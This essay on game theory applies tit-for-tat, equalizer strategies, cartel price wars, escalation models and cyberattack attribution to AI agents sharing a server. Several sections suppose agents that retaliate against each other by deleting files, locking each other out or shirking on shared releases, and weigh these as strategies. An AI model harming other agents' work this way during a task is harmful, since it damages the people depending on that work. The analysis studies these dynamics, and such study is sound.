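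The reason may be that contrition repairs only the contrite player's own mistakes, while generosity can end an echo of retaliation whoever started it. When a contrite player defects by mistake against a tit-for-tat player, it accepts one retaliation and the feud ends. When the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, the contrite player retaliates, the tit-for-tat player copies that defection, and the echo begins. Contrition therefore relies on the partner to repair its own mistakes, which most of the 63 entries could not do because they were written for a game without errors.

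Van Lange and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Bendor, Kramer and Stout among the simulations in which generous versions of tit-for-tat coped with noise better than the strict version. In that study's computer tournament, the entries that did well tended to cooperate more than their partners did, and tit-for-tat did rather badly.

The 2005 competition had 165 programs and an error rate of 10%. DBS came third, with an average of 408 points per match. The two programs above it placed higher by colluding. Each entrant could submit up to 20 programs, and some used 19 of theirs to give points to the twentieth. Au and Nau calculate that DBS would have won if teams had been limited to ten programs. Even the winner, which averaged 434 points, was far from sustained cooperation, since 200 rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned 600.

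In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), the leaders of the noisy tournaments were strategies trained against more than 170 opponents and one strategy designed by a person. Hutter identifies the human-designed strategy as DBS, which came first among 176 strategies at an error rate of 5%. In his own comparison against 239 strategies, DBS was again the best of the earlier strategies whenever there was noise. Longterm TFT beat the generous and contrite versions of TFT but could not match the leaders, because many of the 239 are simple programs that an exploitative player can score highly against. Hutter warns that a tournament score depends on the pool of opponents and doesn't show how a strategy would do once other people study it and adapt.

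Which strategy wins also depends on the payoffs. Boerlijst and colleagues simulated populations that started from permanent defection, with new strategies appearing at random. With T = 5.5, contrite players or their close relatives took over in 79 of 100 runs. Remorse, a strategy that cooperates only when it is in bad standing or after mutual cooperation, won the other 21. With T = 3.5, the contrite family won 71 runs and Pavlov's family 20, and the other 9 ended in a pattern that earns only 2 points per round. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalyses Axelrod's first tournament and some later data, and concludes that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, its payoffs and the measure of success.

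Results for players who take turns, as agents on a server more or less do, depend on which strategies the modeller allows. Boerlijst and colleagues found that all their turn-taking simulations settled on contrite tit-for-tat or mixtures resembling it. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) considered every strategy with at most two internal states and found a cooperative alliance led by a different strategy, Forgiver. Contrite tit-for-tat as Gevers describes it has three states (content, provoked and contrite), so that version would have been excluded from their study.

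Gevers placed agents on a grid where they lose energy every round, die when it runs out and reproduce when they have plenty. Harsher conditions favoured more generosity. When mistakes or potential defectors were more common, contrite agents did best. This is a student paper. Its agents play whichever neighbour is free each round and move to a random nearby cell if none is, so the results may not carry over to two agents that have to share a directory.

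Two good remedies can also fail when they play each other. Suppose A is contrite and B plays Pavlov. After a slip by A, B defects and A accepts the punishment. But B has just earned 5, so it defects again. A now retaliates, both defect, and B switches to cooperation just as A delivers another justified punishment. B earns 0 and goes back to defecting. The players repeat this three-round cycle, averaging 2 points each per round, until another error ends it. Boerlijst and colleagues calculate that, with the usual payoffs and rare errors, the long-run average is 2.33. That is barely above the 2.25 that two plain tit-for-tat players earn, although each of these strategies earns nearly 3 against its own kind. Agents from two developers could each pass a test against copies of themselves and still get stuck retaliating against each other.

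### Generosity among people

Van Lange and colleagues tested generosity on human participants, who decided in each round how many coins to give a partner that was actually a program. In one condition the program returned as many coins as it had received, and in another it returned one more, which the psychologists call "tit for tat plus 1". Noise sometimes made an outcome worse than the giver had intended, and only the giver knew. Depending on the condition, the noise affected the participant's choices, the partner's or both.

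With noise, participants cooperated more with the partner who added a coin, and this small bonus overcame the damage that noise did under strict reciprocity. The bonus differs from random forgiveness because it is small and comes in every round. The experiment doesn't show how well it would work against someone who tried to exploit it, since the program never varied its rule. Van Lange and colleagues acknowledge that generosity may backfire with competitive people, particularly when they can't pass off their selfish moves as accidents.

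### When each player sees only its own evidence

Private signals make even the decision to punish difficult to justify. Suppose A and B have agreed to cooperate and to punish any defection, and A's monitoring script reports that B has deleted a file. If A believes B is keeping to the agreement, A must conclude that the report is a false alarm. B hasn't seen the report, so it would mistake a punishment for an unprovoked attack and retaliate. A would therefore do better to ignore the report, but if B can work this out, it can delete files without being punished.

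A public signal would avoid this problem, because both players would know when a punishment should start and end. With private signals, they have no shared schedule. The more A trusts B, the less reason A has to carry out the punishment that keeps B trustworthy.

One way out is to make A willing to punish without having to work out what B has seen. Boerlijst and colleagues describe "equalizer" strategies, which give the partner the same long-run payoff whatever it does. An equalizer that fixes the partner's payoff at 3 cooperates with these probabilities:

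| Outcome of the last round | Chance that the equalizer cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 |
| Only the partner defected | 1/3 |
| Only the equalizer defected | 1 |
| Both defected | 2/3 |

Against a permanent defector, this strategy cooperates half the time, so the defector earns 5 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 3. A partner who always cooperates also earns 3. If both players use such strategies, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, so each is willing to follow its own rule for when to punish, forgive or cooperate.

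The economists Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki used this kind of indifference to construct cooperative equilibria for the prisoner's dilemma with private signals. A player in such an equilibrium doesn't need to guess what its partner has seen, because its best choice is the same regardless.

A short calculation gives the cost of imperfect signals. Let e now be the chance that B misreads A's move, in either direction. Defecting against a cooperating B gains A 2 points and raises the chance of a bad signal from e to 1 − e. To leave A indifferent, a bad signal must cost A an average of 2/(1 − 2e) points in later rounds. But even if A always cooperates, it sets off a bad signal in a fraction e of rounds and pays that cost each time. A's average is therefore

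3 − 2e/(1 − 2e),

or about 2.98 at an error rate of 1% and 2.75 at 10%.

Players can also forgive less often when signals are noisier. For very patient players, the equalizer in the table forgives a partner's lone defection a third of the time when signals are perfect, about 32% of the time when 1% of signals are wrong, and about 13% of the time when 10% are wrong. A less reliable signal separates guilt from innocence less well, so B has to act on it more often to have the same deterrent effect. This runs against the natural advice to be more lenient when the evidence is poor, and it means B punishes innocent partners more often.

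Such play is fragile because neither player gains by keeping its strategy. Boerlijst and colleagues note that one player can switch to any other strategy without penalty, but if both switch, they will probably no longer be in equilibrium. The probabilities also have to be exactly right. If B forgives slightly more often than it should, A does better by defecting, and B has to know A's payoffs to find the right probability. B can't detect a mistake from its own score, because A's strategy holds that score constant for as long as A keeps to it. B would learn that it had become too lenient only after A had begun to take advantage.

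## What happens when agents misjudge how much effort or force was used?

Agents can often judge each other's effort only by its results. Suppose two agents, A and B, build a software release together in every round. The release passes its tests with probability 0.9 if both work carefully and 0.6 if one shirks. Both agents see whether it passed, but neither sees how carefully the other worked, so a failure may mean shirking or bad luck.

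When both agents work carefully, each earns an average of 2 points a round, including rounds that end in failure. An agent that shirks earns 0.5 points more in that round, even after its share of the losses from extra failures. If the agents stop working together, each earns 0. The discount factor δ is 0.9, so if both worked carefully forever, each would earn a discounted total of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 points.

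The agents can't punish shirking, because they never see it, but they can punish failure. Suppose they agree to stop working together for T rounds after every failed release and then start again. The relationship is then worth V at the start of a working round, where

V = 2 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 0.9ᵀV).

Each agent gets 2 now. The release passes with probability 0.9, and the next round is then another working round. It fails with probability 0.1, and the agents earn nothing for T rounds before they resume working.

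Shirking raises the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.4. Each agent loses 0.9(1 − 0.9ᵀ)V after a failure, so shirking increases an agent's expected loss by 0.3 times that amount. The rule deters shirking if this increase is above 0.5.

| Rounds of suspension | Value of the relationship | Expected loss from shirking once | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 18.3 | 0.495 | No |
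| 2 | 17.1 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 5 | 14.6 | 1.62 | Yes |
| Forever | 10.5 | 2.84 | Yes |

A one-round suspension is slightly too short to deter shirking. Two rounds are enough, and longer suspensions only lose more cooperation. But even the two-round rule lowers the value of the relationship from 20 to about 17.1. All of that loss comes from punishing accidents, because neither agent gains by shirking under the rule, so neither does it. The agents work for ten rounds on average before a failure and then sit out two, so they spend a sixth of their time in suspension.

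### Why the innocent have to pay

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) works out this logic for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less in order to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals produce, and the price also falls when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree that whenever the price drops below a set trigger, they will return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again. A firm that secretly overproduces earns more at once but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the gain from producing slightly more balances the added risk of a price war.

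No firm in this equilibrium ever cheats. Each can work out that its rivals have no reason to, so it can conclude that a low price reflects weak demand. The firms start the price war anyway. Green and Porter explain that if firms ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk, and restraint would no longer be in any firm's interest.

Agents that can talk may find it hard to keep to the suspension. After a failed release, starting again at once would be worth 17.1 to each agent, while waiting two rounds is worth only 13.8. Both know that neither shirked, so both would welcome a message proposing to skip the suspension. But if they expect to skip it every time, each agent does better by shirking. Talking could therefore remove the only thing that keeps the agents working, although it can clear things up when a script misfires.

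One advantage of suspension over tit-for-tat is that it can't set off an echo, because the failed release is a public signal and both agents know how long the suspension will last. Neither can gain by working alone during the suspension, just as no firm gains by restricting its output alone in a price war.

Green and Porter argue that repeated price wars, which economists had often taken as a sign that a cartel was breaking down, may be part of a stable one. In their example of an industry with weekly prices, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and each price war lasts ten weeks, so a price war breaks out about once a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, an industry that Green and Porter believe fits their assumptions well. Somebody reading the server's logs might likewise see agents refusing to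 work together every few weeks and wrongly conclude that one of them had been cheating.

### How much of the loss is avoidable?

The two-round rule is somewhat harsher than it needs to be. After each failure, A and B could toss a shared coin weighted so that they suspend work for two rounds about 53% of the time and otherwise carry on. The expected loss from shirking would then equal the gain, and the relationship would be worth 18.3.

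A rule that always punishes both agents equally, and has both work whenever they aren't suspended, can't do better than this. Let p be the chance of failure when both work, q the chance when one shirks, and g the gain from shirking. By the same reasoning as for misread moves, where each bad signal had to cost enough to cancel the gain from defecting, the average loss per working round is at least

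pg/(q − p),

which is 0.1 × 0.5/0.3, or about 0.17 points, in this example. The discount factor does not appear in the expression, so more patience doesn't reduce the loss. Better evidence does. If one agent's shirking lowered the chance of success to 0.3 instead of 0.6, the loss would halve. If releases failed 30% of the time when both worked and 60% when one shirked, it would rise to 0.5 points, a quarter of what cooperation earns.

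Firms in a cartel could also fight a longer price war after a deeper fall in price, a variant that Green and Porter mention, but they have little need to vary the punishment. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) showed that the best scheme that treats all firms alike can need only two levels of output. The important choice is which prices lead to each level.

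In Green and Porter's model, the other firms cannot punish a suspect separately, because all of them sell the same product at the same price. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) shows that players can avoid the loss if the public evidence distinguishes one player's cheating from another's. More exactly, there must be ways of playing the game such that, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. Sufficiently patient players can then sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least what it could secure on its own, including the payoffs from uninterrupted cooperation.

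The release fails this condition because the chance of success is 0.6 whichever agent shirks. Suppose A and B now write separate halves, and the tests show which half failed.

| | Release passes | A's half fails | B's half fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both work** | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **A shirks** | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| **B shirks** | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The overall chance of success is unchanged, but A no longer suffers for B's failures. When A's half fails, A can compensate B with 1.67 points, perhaps by taking over some of B's chores. Shirking then reduces A's expected payoff by 0.3 × 1.67 = 0.5 points, which cancels the gain from shirking. If both work, each gives compensation as often as it receives it, the release continues in every round, and the relationship keeps its full value of 20. This assumes that B gains as much from the chores as A loses by doing them.

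Accidents still lead to penalties, but what one agent loses goes to another. Contrite tit-for-tat is similar because the culprit takes a loss while the victim gains. So for agents that share a job, a test that identifies whose part failed may be more useful than a more precise measure of overall quality.

### Blows that grow and blows that fade

Proportional retaliation, unlike suspension, has no length that both sides know in advance, because each side judges how hard the last blow was and then decides how hard to hit back. In a simple model, each reply is k times the last blow, plus a constant c. The constant might represent a minimum response, such as a lockout that does some damage however short it is.

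| Reply number | k = 0.8, c = 1, first blow 1 | k = 0.8, c = 1, first blow 10 | k = 1.1, c = 0, first blow 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 117 |

When k is below 1, the blows settle at c/(1 − k), which is 5 here, however hard the first one was. If c is also zero, they die out. When k is above 1, they grow without limit, even though each reply here is only 10% too strong. The early rounds don't reliably show which will happen. After five replies, the blows that will eventually settle have reached 3.7, while those that will keep growing have reached only 1.6.

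A negative constant describes a player who overlooks a little harm. With k = 1.1 and c = −1, any blow below 10 leads to smaller and smaller replies, and any blow above 10 leads to larger and larger ones. Such agents could tolerate each other's small mistakes for months and then escalate after a single large one.

A and B may also have different multipliers. If A returns 1.2 times the force it receives and B returns 0.8 times, each full exchange multiplies the force by 0.96, and the conflict slowly fades. This happens whenever the product of the two multipliers is below 1, so a restrained agent can make up for a somewhat aggressive partner. At 1.3 and 0.8, the product is 1.04, so the conflict still grows, but more slowly than it would without B's restraint.

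Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who turned to the study of war, found the same condition for arms races. In his equations, two countries hold armaments x and y, which change at the rates

dx/dt = ay − mx + u

dy/dt = bx − ny + v.

Here a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, m and n measure how strongly the cost of its own weapons restrains it, and u and v measure its standing grievances. The first country stops arming when x = (a/m)y + u/m, so a/m is its multiplier and u/m is its constant. The race settles if (a/m)(b/n) is below 1, which means ab is less than mn. Grievances affect the level at which the race settles but not whether it settles, so removing them can't by itself stabilise a race in which both sides overreact.

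*Towards Decision Support in Reciprocation* (Polevoy, de Weerdt and Jonker, 2018) models agents whose actions range from harm to help. Each action is a weighted average of the partner's last action and the agent's own "kindness", a fixed inclination to help. The weight on the partner's action can't be above 1, so these agents can't escalate, and their actions always settle unless both sides copy each other exactly. For example, if two agents give both parts equal weight and have kindness 0 and 0.5, their actions settle at 1/6 and 1/3. In a larger group, if one agent keeps referring back to its own kindness while the rest only average what they and others last did, the whole group ends up at that agent's level of kindness. The model shows how proportional reciprocators end up, but it doesn't cover agents that overreact without knowing it, which are the dangerous ones.

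### People who try to match a force

People who try to return exactly the force they received may still press harder. Shergill, Bays and colleagues tested six pairs of participants in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003). Each participant rested their left index finger under a lever fitted with a force sensor. A motor first pressed on one participant's finger with 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds at a time. The experimenters told each of them to apply the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

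The force rose in every pair, by an average of 3.2 newtons over eight turns, or 38% a turn. At that rate, a force grows about thirteenfold in eight turns.

To find out why, the researchers had another 12 people match a force that the motor applied to their finger. People consistently pressed too hard when they used their other hand directly, but came much closer when they controlled the motor with a joystick. The researchers propose that the brain predicts what a movement will feel like and reduces the expected sensation, so a self-made force feels weaker than an equal force from outside, and that it can't make its usual prediction with a joystick. They estimate that people feel their own force at about half strength, and conclude that two children who each insist the other hit harder may both be reporting what they felt.

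In the growth model, this bias could raise either the multiplier, k, or the constant. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (Valè, Tomić and colleagues, 2025) combined new measurements with data from earlier experiments to decide between the two, and found strong evidence that the weakening grows in proportion to the force, so the bias raises k. If nothing else affected people's replies, a pair with this bias would keep pressing harder until their fingers could not stand any more force.

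Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, tested forces up to 10 newtons and had participants feel and return each force with the same finger. People working alone with a robot returned too much force when the original was below 2 newtons and too little when it was above. Sixteen pairs separated by a curtain then exchanged forces six times per trial, and the forces moved towards about 2 to 3 newtons. This is what would happen if each person multiplied the force they received by a number below 1 and added a positive constant.

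The earlier pairs may have been on the same path. They started at 0.25 newtons and ended near the level where Takagi's pairs settled, so their experiment never covered the range where people return too little. With k = 0.8 and c = 0.5, for example, a force that starts at 0.25 grows more than eightfold in eight turns but never passes 2.5. Takagi and colleagues also object that matching a force between one's two hands differs from pressing on somebody else, where the only sensation comes from the pressing finger. They don't dispute that the brain weakens self-produced sensations, but they doubt that this alone explains what pairs do.

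Another 15 pairs did the task face to face. In 11 of them, both partners returned much less force than they received, and the force quickly died down. In the other four, neither partner did this. Something about being face to face outweighed any bias towards pressing too hard, but the researchers can't say whether it was eye contact, physical closeness or the sight of the partner's reaction.

Couples in a more hostile game also didn't escalate. McCurry, May and Donaldson (2024), in *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict*, had romantic partners compete to press a button first over 30 rounds. The winner of each round chose how loud a blast of noise to send to the loser's headphones, on a scale from 1 to 8. The partners retaliated, but the blasts didn't get louder over the game. This doesn't fit one theory of domestic conflict, which holds that each partner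 retaliates slightly harder than they were hit (a multiplier above 1). Making the winner wait 5 to 15 seconds before choosing reduced aggression. The participants were mostly young student couples in a laboratory, and the noise was capped, so the result may not hold for serious violence.

### Giving and taking

People can also misjudge a harm when they know its exact size. In *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* (2008), the psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues report five experiments with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money. Some dictators started with $100 and gave part of it to the other player, while others started with nothing and took part of the other player's $100. Giving $50 and taking $50 both leave each player with $50.

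When the players swapped roles, those who had been given money returned about as much as they had received. Those who had money taken from them were more selfish, even though the outcome was identical. Over repeated swaps, taking tended to escalate. The psychologists conclude that people reciprocate based on what they think an act meant, and rule out the simple explanation that losing money hurts more than gaining it pleases. Krakovsky reports in *How Conflicts Escalate* that recipients judged a partner who gave them $50 to be more generous than one who took only $30 and left them with $70.

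Krakovsky writes that takers also don't realise how greedy they appear. Each side then thinks its own behaviour was reasonable and the other's reply excessive. Keysar concludes that repaying what one took isn't enough to undo the harm. In the growth model's terms, people in these experiments repaid gifts with a multiplier close to 1 and retaliated against taking with a higher one.

### Which of these biases could software have?

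Sensations that people produce themselves feel weaker because the nervous system predicts how the body's own movements will feel, so there is no reason to expect a program that reads a number from a log to read its own numbers as smaller. A short wait seems to calm anger in couples, and anger is also a bodily response, but a forced delay could still help agents by giving them time to check the facts.

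Unequal logging could have the same effect as weakened sensation. If A and B each delete forty of the other's files, A's log may fill with missing-file errors, failed tests and repeated attempts caused by B's deletion, but it records A's own deletion as one successful command. The errors A caused are in B's log, which A may not be able to read. If A judged harm by the errors in its own log, it would underestimate the harm it had done.

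Suppose each agent notices all the damage it suffers but only 80% of the damage it inflicts, because the rest falls on jobs it can't see. An agent that suffers 10 units of damage and tries to inflict the same amount will inflict 12.5, because it sees only 10 of them. Each reply is therefore 1.25 times as damaging as the one before, and ten replies increase the damage about ninefold, even though both agents are trying to be fair.

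Random errors alone are less dangerous than systematic bias. If an agent is equally likely to return 20% too much or 20% too little force, one error of each kind multiplies the force by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so most exchanges slowly shrink. In a few exchanges, a long run of overestimates can still make the force very large. One way to remove systematic bias would be for both agents to measure damage from the same log in the same unit, such as minutes of lost work.

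The difference between giving and taking may also matter in how a record words an event. "B took 30 of your 100 processor hours" and "B left you 70 of your 100 processor hours" describe the same outcome. A program that only compares quantities would treat them alike, but an agent built on a language model might not, since it learned from text by people who treat them differently.

### Help in degrees, and replying with a little less

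Help can vary in size too. In 1998, the biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed a strategy called raise-the-stakes, which starts with a small contribution and increases it whenever the partner matches or exceeds it. Starting small limits the loss to a partner who gives nothing. Lindi Wahl and Martin Nowak later analysed rules in which each contribution is a multiple of the partner's last one plus a constant, the same form as the growth model.

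With help, though, the danger is decline rather than escalation. If two agents each return 90% of the help they receive and add nothing, help falls to about a third of its original level after ten replies and eventually disappears. An agent that undervalues B's code reviews, because it sees only the two comments and not the hours of reading, could start such a decline without meaning to. In the experiment by Van Lange and colleagues, the program that always gave back one coin more than it received avoided this decline.

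A better rule is to return full help for full help and to reduce help by only part of any shortfall. Suppose 10 is the most an agent can contribute, and A contributes k = 0.6 times B's last contribution plus c = 4. If B contributes 10, so does A. If B contributes only 5 by mistake, A contributes 3 + 4 = 7. If B follows the same rule, B then contributes 8.2 and A 8.9, and their contributions keep rising toward 10. This is the graded form of generous tit-for-tat, and it has the same weakness, because a partner who never contributes still gets 4 a round.

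A can ignore up to 44% of a shortfall and still give B a reason to contribute fully, if δ is 0.9 and each point of help lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2. When B contributes one more point, it loses 1 now and gets k more points from A in the next round, worth 2k. B gains by contributing as long as 0.9 × 2k is above 1, so k must be more than about 0.56, which means A must respond to more than about 56% of any shortfall.

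The same reasoning supports replying to harm with slightly less harm than one received. If both agents have the logging bias above, each agent's actual reply will be 1.25 times as large as it intends, so each should aim for less than 80% of the damage it believes it suffered. If only A holds back and B keeps returning 1.25 times what it gets, A has to aim below 64%, so that its actual reply is less than 80% of the damage.

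A's reply must still be strong enough to deter B. If B gains half a point for every point of damage it does to A, and δ is 0.9, A has to return at least 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of the damage. Any reply between 56% and 80% both deters B and lets the conflict fade. But if B gains 0.8 points for every point of damage, A has to return at least 89%. Given B's bias, a reply that strong makes the conflict grow, so no fixed multiplier can both deter B and let the conflict fade.

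## What happens when the victim cannot tell who acted?

Suppose three agents on the server, A, B and C, each play tit-for-tat separately with the other two. C deletes some of A's files through a service account that all three share. A can see the deletion but not who made it. It blames B, which has been clearing out old storage all week.

| Round | What happens | How A sees it | How B sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
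| 1 | C deletes A's files | B attacks A | Nothing has happened |
| 2 | A locks B out, B cooperates | A punishes B | A attacks without cause |
| 3 | B locks A out, A cooperates | B attacks again | B punishes A |
| 4 | A locks B out, B cooperates | A punishes B | A attacks again |
| 5 | B locks A out, A cooperates | B attacks again | B punishes A |

From round 2 on, A and B are in the same echo that a false alarm sets off between two players. At an error rate of 1%, each loses about 150 points before another error ends the echo. C gained 2 points from the deletion and is still at peace with both.

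A has better grounds for its mistake than a player who misreads a move, because its files really are gone. Checking whether an attack took place will only make A more confident that B was responsible. By round 3, B has locked A out, so the accusation has started to come true. If A reads the log after round 10, it will find four real attacks by B and one deletion that looks like the start of the series. Proof that C made the deletion would clear B of the first harm but not of the four lockouts. The feud also protects C, because the next time files disappear, A will suspect B, which keeps attacking it.

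The feud depends on B knowing who locked it out. Baliga and colleagues describe a similar chain among three countries and point out that a victim who can't identify its attacker may not retaliate, so misattribution might prevent a wider conflict. How well this works depends on how readily victims retaliate on a guess. If each blow provokes a reply with probability r, the chain averages 1/(1 − r) blows, counting the first, which is 2 when r is 50% and 10 when r is 90%. Hitting the wrong target doesn't change this average, but it draws in new parties.

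### How a victim should divide its suspicion

Baliga and colleagues model the choice A faced after round 1, with one defender and n possible attackers.

- With probability γ, one attacker, picked at random, gets an opportunity to attack. Otherwise nobody does.
- Attacker i gains xᵢ if it attacks and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The gain varies, and only the attacker knows it.
- The defender sees a signal s, which stands for all its evidence. The signal has probability πᵢ(s) if i attacked and π₀(s) if nobody did. One possible signal, the null signal, looks like business as usual, and the defender never retaliates after it.
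- The defender may then retaliate against one or more attackers. Retaliating against i is worth yᵢ if i is guilty and yᵢ − 1 if i is innocent. The attack itself costs the defender K, which is more than retaliation can win back.

The benefit yᵢ could come from stopping an attack in progress, from a reputation for hitting back or from the satisfaction of revenge. Let pᵢ be the probability that i attacks when it has the opportunity. Before seeing any evidence, the defender puts the chance of an attack by i at aᵢ = γpᵢ/n, and the chance of no attack, a₀, at 1 minus the sum of these. By Bayes' rule, the probability that i is guilty after signal s is

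aᵢπᵢ(s) / (a₀π₀(s) + a₁π₁(s) + … + aₙπₙ(s)).

Retaliating against i is worth yᵢ minus the probability that i is innocent, so the defender retaliates when the probability of guilt is above 1 − yᵢ. If yᵢ is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75% sure that i is guilty.

An attacker compares its gain with the extra risk of punishment. If rᵢ(s) is the probability that the defender retaliates against i after signal s, then i attacks when xᵢ is above the sum, over all signals, of

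(πᵢ(s) − π₀(s)) × rᵢ(s).

Only the difference between the two probabilities matters. If A would lock B out whatever the evidence, B would gain nothing by leaving A's files alone.

Bayes' rule also explains how accurate technical evidence can support a false accusation. In 1998, American investigators blamed Iraq for the three teenagers' intrusions, which had come through an address in Abu Dhabi. Suppose, for illustration, that the investigators had thought Iraq ten times as likely to attack as independent hackers, and both equally likely to go through Abu Dhabi. After finding the address, they would have been 91% sure that Iraq was responsible, as sure as they were before tracing the attack.

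### Why one aggressor makes the others bolder

Suppose A finds files missing, and the log entry would look the same whether B or C had deleted them. False alarms never happen, and A gains 0.6 from punishing a guilty agent, so it retaliates against anyone who is more than 40% likely to be guilty. If B and C attack equally often, each is 50% likely to be guilty, and A locks out both. (The model allows this. It can't happen if the benefit of retaliating is always below one half.)

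If B starts to attack three times as often as C, B's share of the suspicion rises to 75% and C's falls to 25%, so A locks out only B. C can then delete files without punishment, and therefore does so more often. In general, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, every attacker attacks at least as often as before. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a country can't deter its adversaries one at a time. If the United States concentrates on China and Russia, other countries can attack more safely, and their attacks make China and Russia less suspect.

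Suspicion depends on how often attackers attack relative to one another, so this does not keep escalating until everyone attacks, and the outcome does not depend on where it starts. If B and C both double their attacks, neither becomes less suspect. In the example, C's share gets back to 40% once C attacks two thirds as often as B, and C then risks punishment again. Some models of crime waves do predict runaway escalation or outcomes that depend on the starting point, because more crime overstretches the police and makes further crime safer.

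The proof that there is only one equilibrium uses the same fact. Suppose there were two. Some attacker's attack rate would increase by the largest proportion from the first to the second. After every signal, the victim would suspect that attacker at least as much as in the first equilibrium, and so would retaliate against it at least as much. The attacker would then have no reason to attack more often, which contradicts the assumption.

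### When better evidence leads to more attacks

In a hypothetical example by Baliga and colleagues, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. In each period, either Israel, Saudi Arabia or neither has an opportunity to attack, with equal probability. Iran then improves its detection of Israeli attacks.

| | No alarm | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Israel attacks, old system** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
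| **Israel attacks, new system** | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **Saudi Arabia attacks, either system** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In this example, Iran never detects an attack that didn't happen. Its benefit from retaliating is 1/4, so it must be more than 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates. An attack is worth either 1 or 1/2 to Israel, with a 4/5 chance that it is worth 1. For Saudi Arabia, an attack is equally likely to be worth 1 or 1/4.

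Under the old system, Israel attacks at 4/5 of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 1/2. After signal 1, the probability that Israel is guilty is

(4/5 × 2/3) / (4/5 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 16/21,

or about 76%, just enough for Iran to retaliate. Signal 2 can come only from a Saudi attack, so Iran retaliates against Saudi Arabia. Israel thus faces retaliation after 2/3 of its attacks and attacks only when it would gain 1. Saudi Arabia faces retaliation after 1/3 of its attacks, which is also enough to stop it from attacking when it would gain only 1/4.

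The new system detects every Israeli attack, but a third of them now produce signal 2, which used to prove that Saudi Arabia had attacked. At the old attack rates, signal 2 would come from a Saudi attack only 5/13 (38%) of the time and from an Israeli attack the other 62%. Iran can no longer retaliate after signal 2, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. These extra attacks lower the probability that signal 1 indicates an Israeli attack to 8/13 (62%), so Iran stops retaliating altogether and Israel also attacks at every opportunity. Israel's attack rate has risen from 4/5 to 1, and Saudi Arabia's from 1/2 to 1.

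The numbers are invented, so the example proves that better detection can backfire, but not that this is common.

Sharper evidence can backfire even with a single suspect. In another example, North Korea can attack the United States in every period and gains 1/3 if it does. The United States gets a benefit of 1/2 from retaliating, so it retaliates if it is more than 50% sure that North Korea attacked and is indifferent at exactly 50%. The alarm is traffic from North Korean servers, which appears after 3/4 of attacks and in 1/4 of periods without an attack.

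Neither side can have a fixed plan. If the United States always retaliated after an alarm, an attack would raise North Korea's risk of punishment by 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. That is more than the gain of 1/3, so North Korea would never attack. But then every alarm would be false, and the United States would not want to retaliate. If it never retaliated, North Korea would always attack. Both must therefore randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. If North Korea attacks with probability p, an alarm means that it is guilty with probability

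(3/4)p / ((3/4)p + (1/4)(1 − p)) = 3p/(1 + 2p).

This is 1/2 when p = 1/4. North Korea is indifferent when (3/4 − 1/4)r = 1/3, so r = 2/3, and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of alarms.

American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they manage to find it in a quarter of attacks. These attacks now produce certain proof, and the ordinary alarm follows only half of all attacks. After an ordinary alarm, the probability of guilt is

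(1/2)p / ((1/2)p + (1/4)(1 − p)) = 2p/(1 + p),

which is 1/2 when p = 1/3. The absence of the code now counts in North Korea's favour, so North Korea has to attack more often before an ordinary alarm justifies retaliation. Certain punishment after proof raises North Korea's risk by only 1/4, which doesn't deter an attack worth 1/3 on its own. The United States must still retaliate after a third of ordinary alarms, because 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/3.

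The attack rate rises from 1/4 to 1/3. The average loss to the United States changes from K/4 to K/3 − 1/24, where K is the loss from one attack and 1/24 is the average gain from retaliating after proof. The United States is worse off whenever K is greater than the benefit of retaliating, which is 1/2.

Other changes to the evidence, or to the means of retaliation, have more predictable effects.

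| Change | Effect on attacks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detect more attacks and always identify the culprit correctly | Never increases them | The culprit faces more retaliation, and nobody else becomes safer |
| Have fewer false alarms | Never increases them | Each alarm is stronger evidence of guilt |
| Detect more attacks, with identification unchanged | Never increases them | False alarms make up a smaller share of alarms |
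| Miss attacks for which the culprit would have gone unpunished anyway | Never increases them | Those attacks no longer confuse the evidence against others |
| Detect more attacks whose culprits are hard to identify | Can increase them | The new detections weaken the evidence against everyone |
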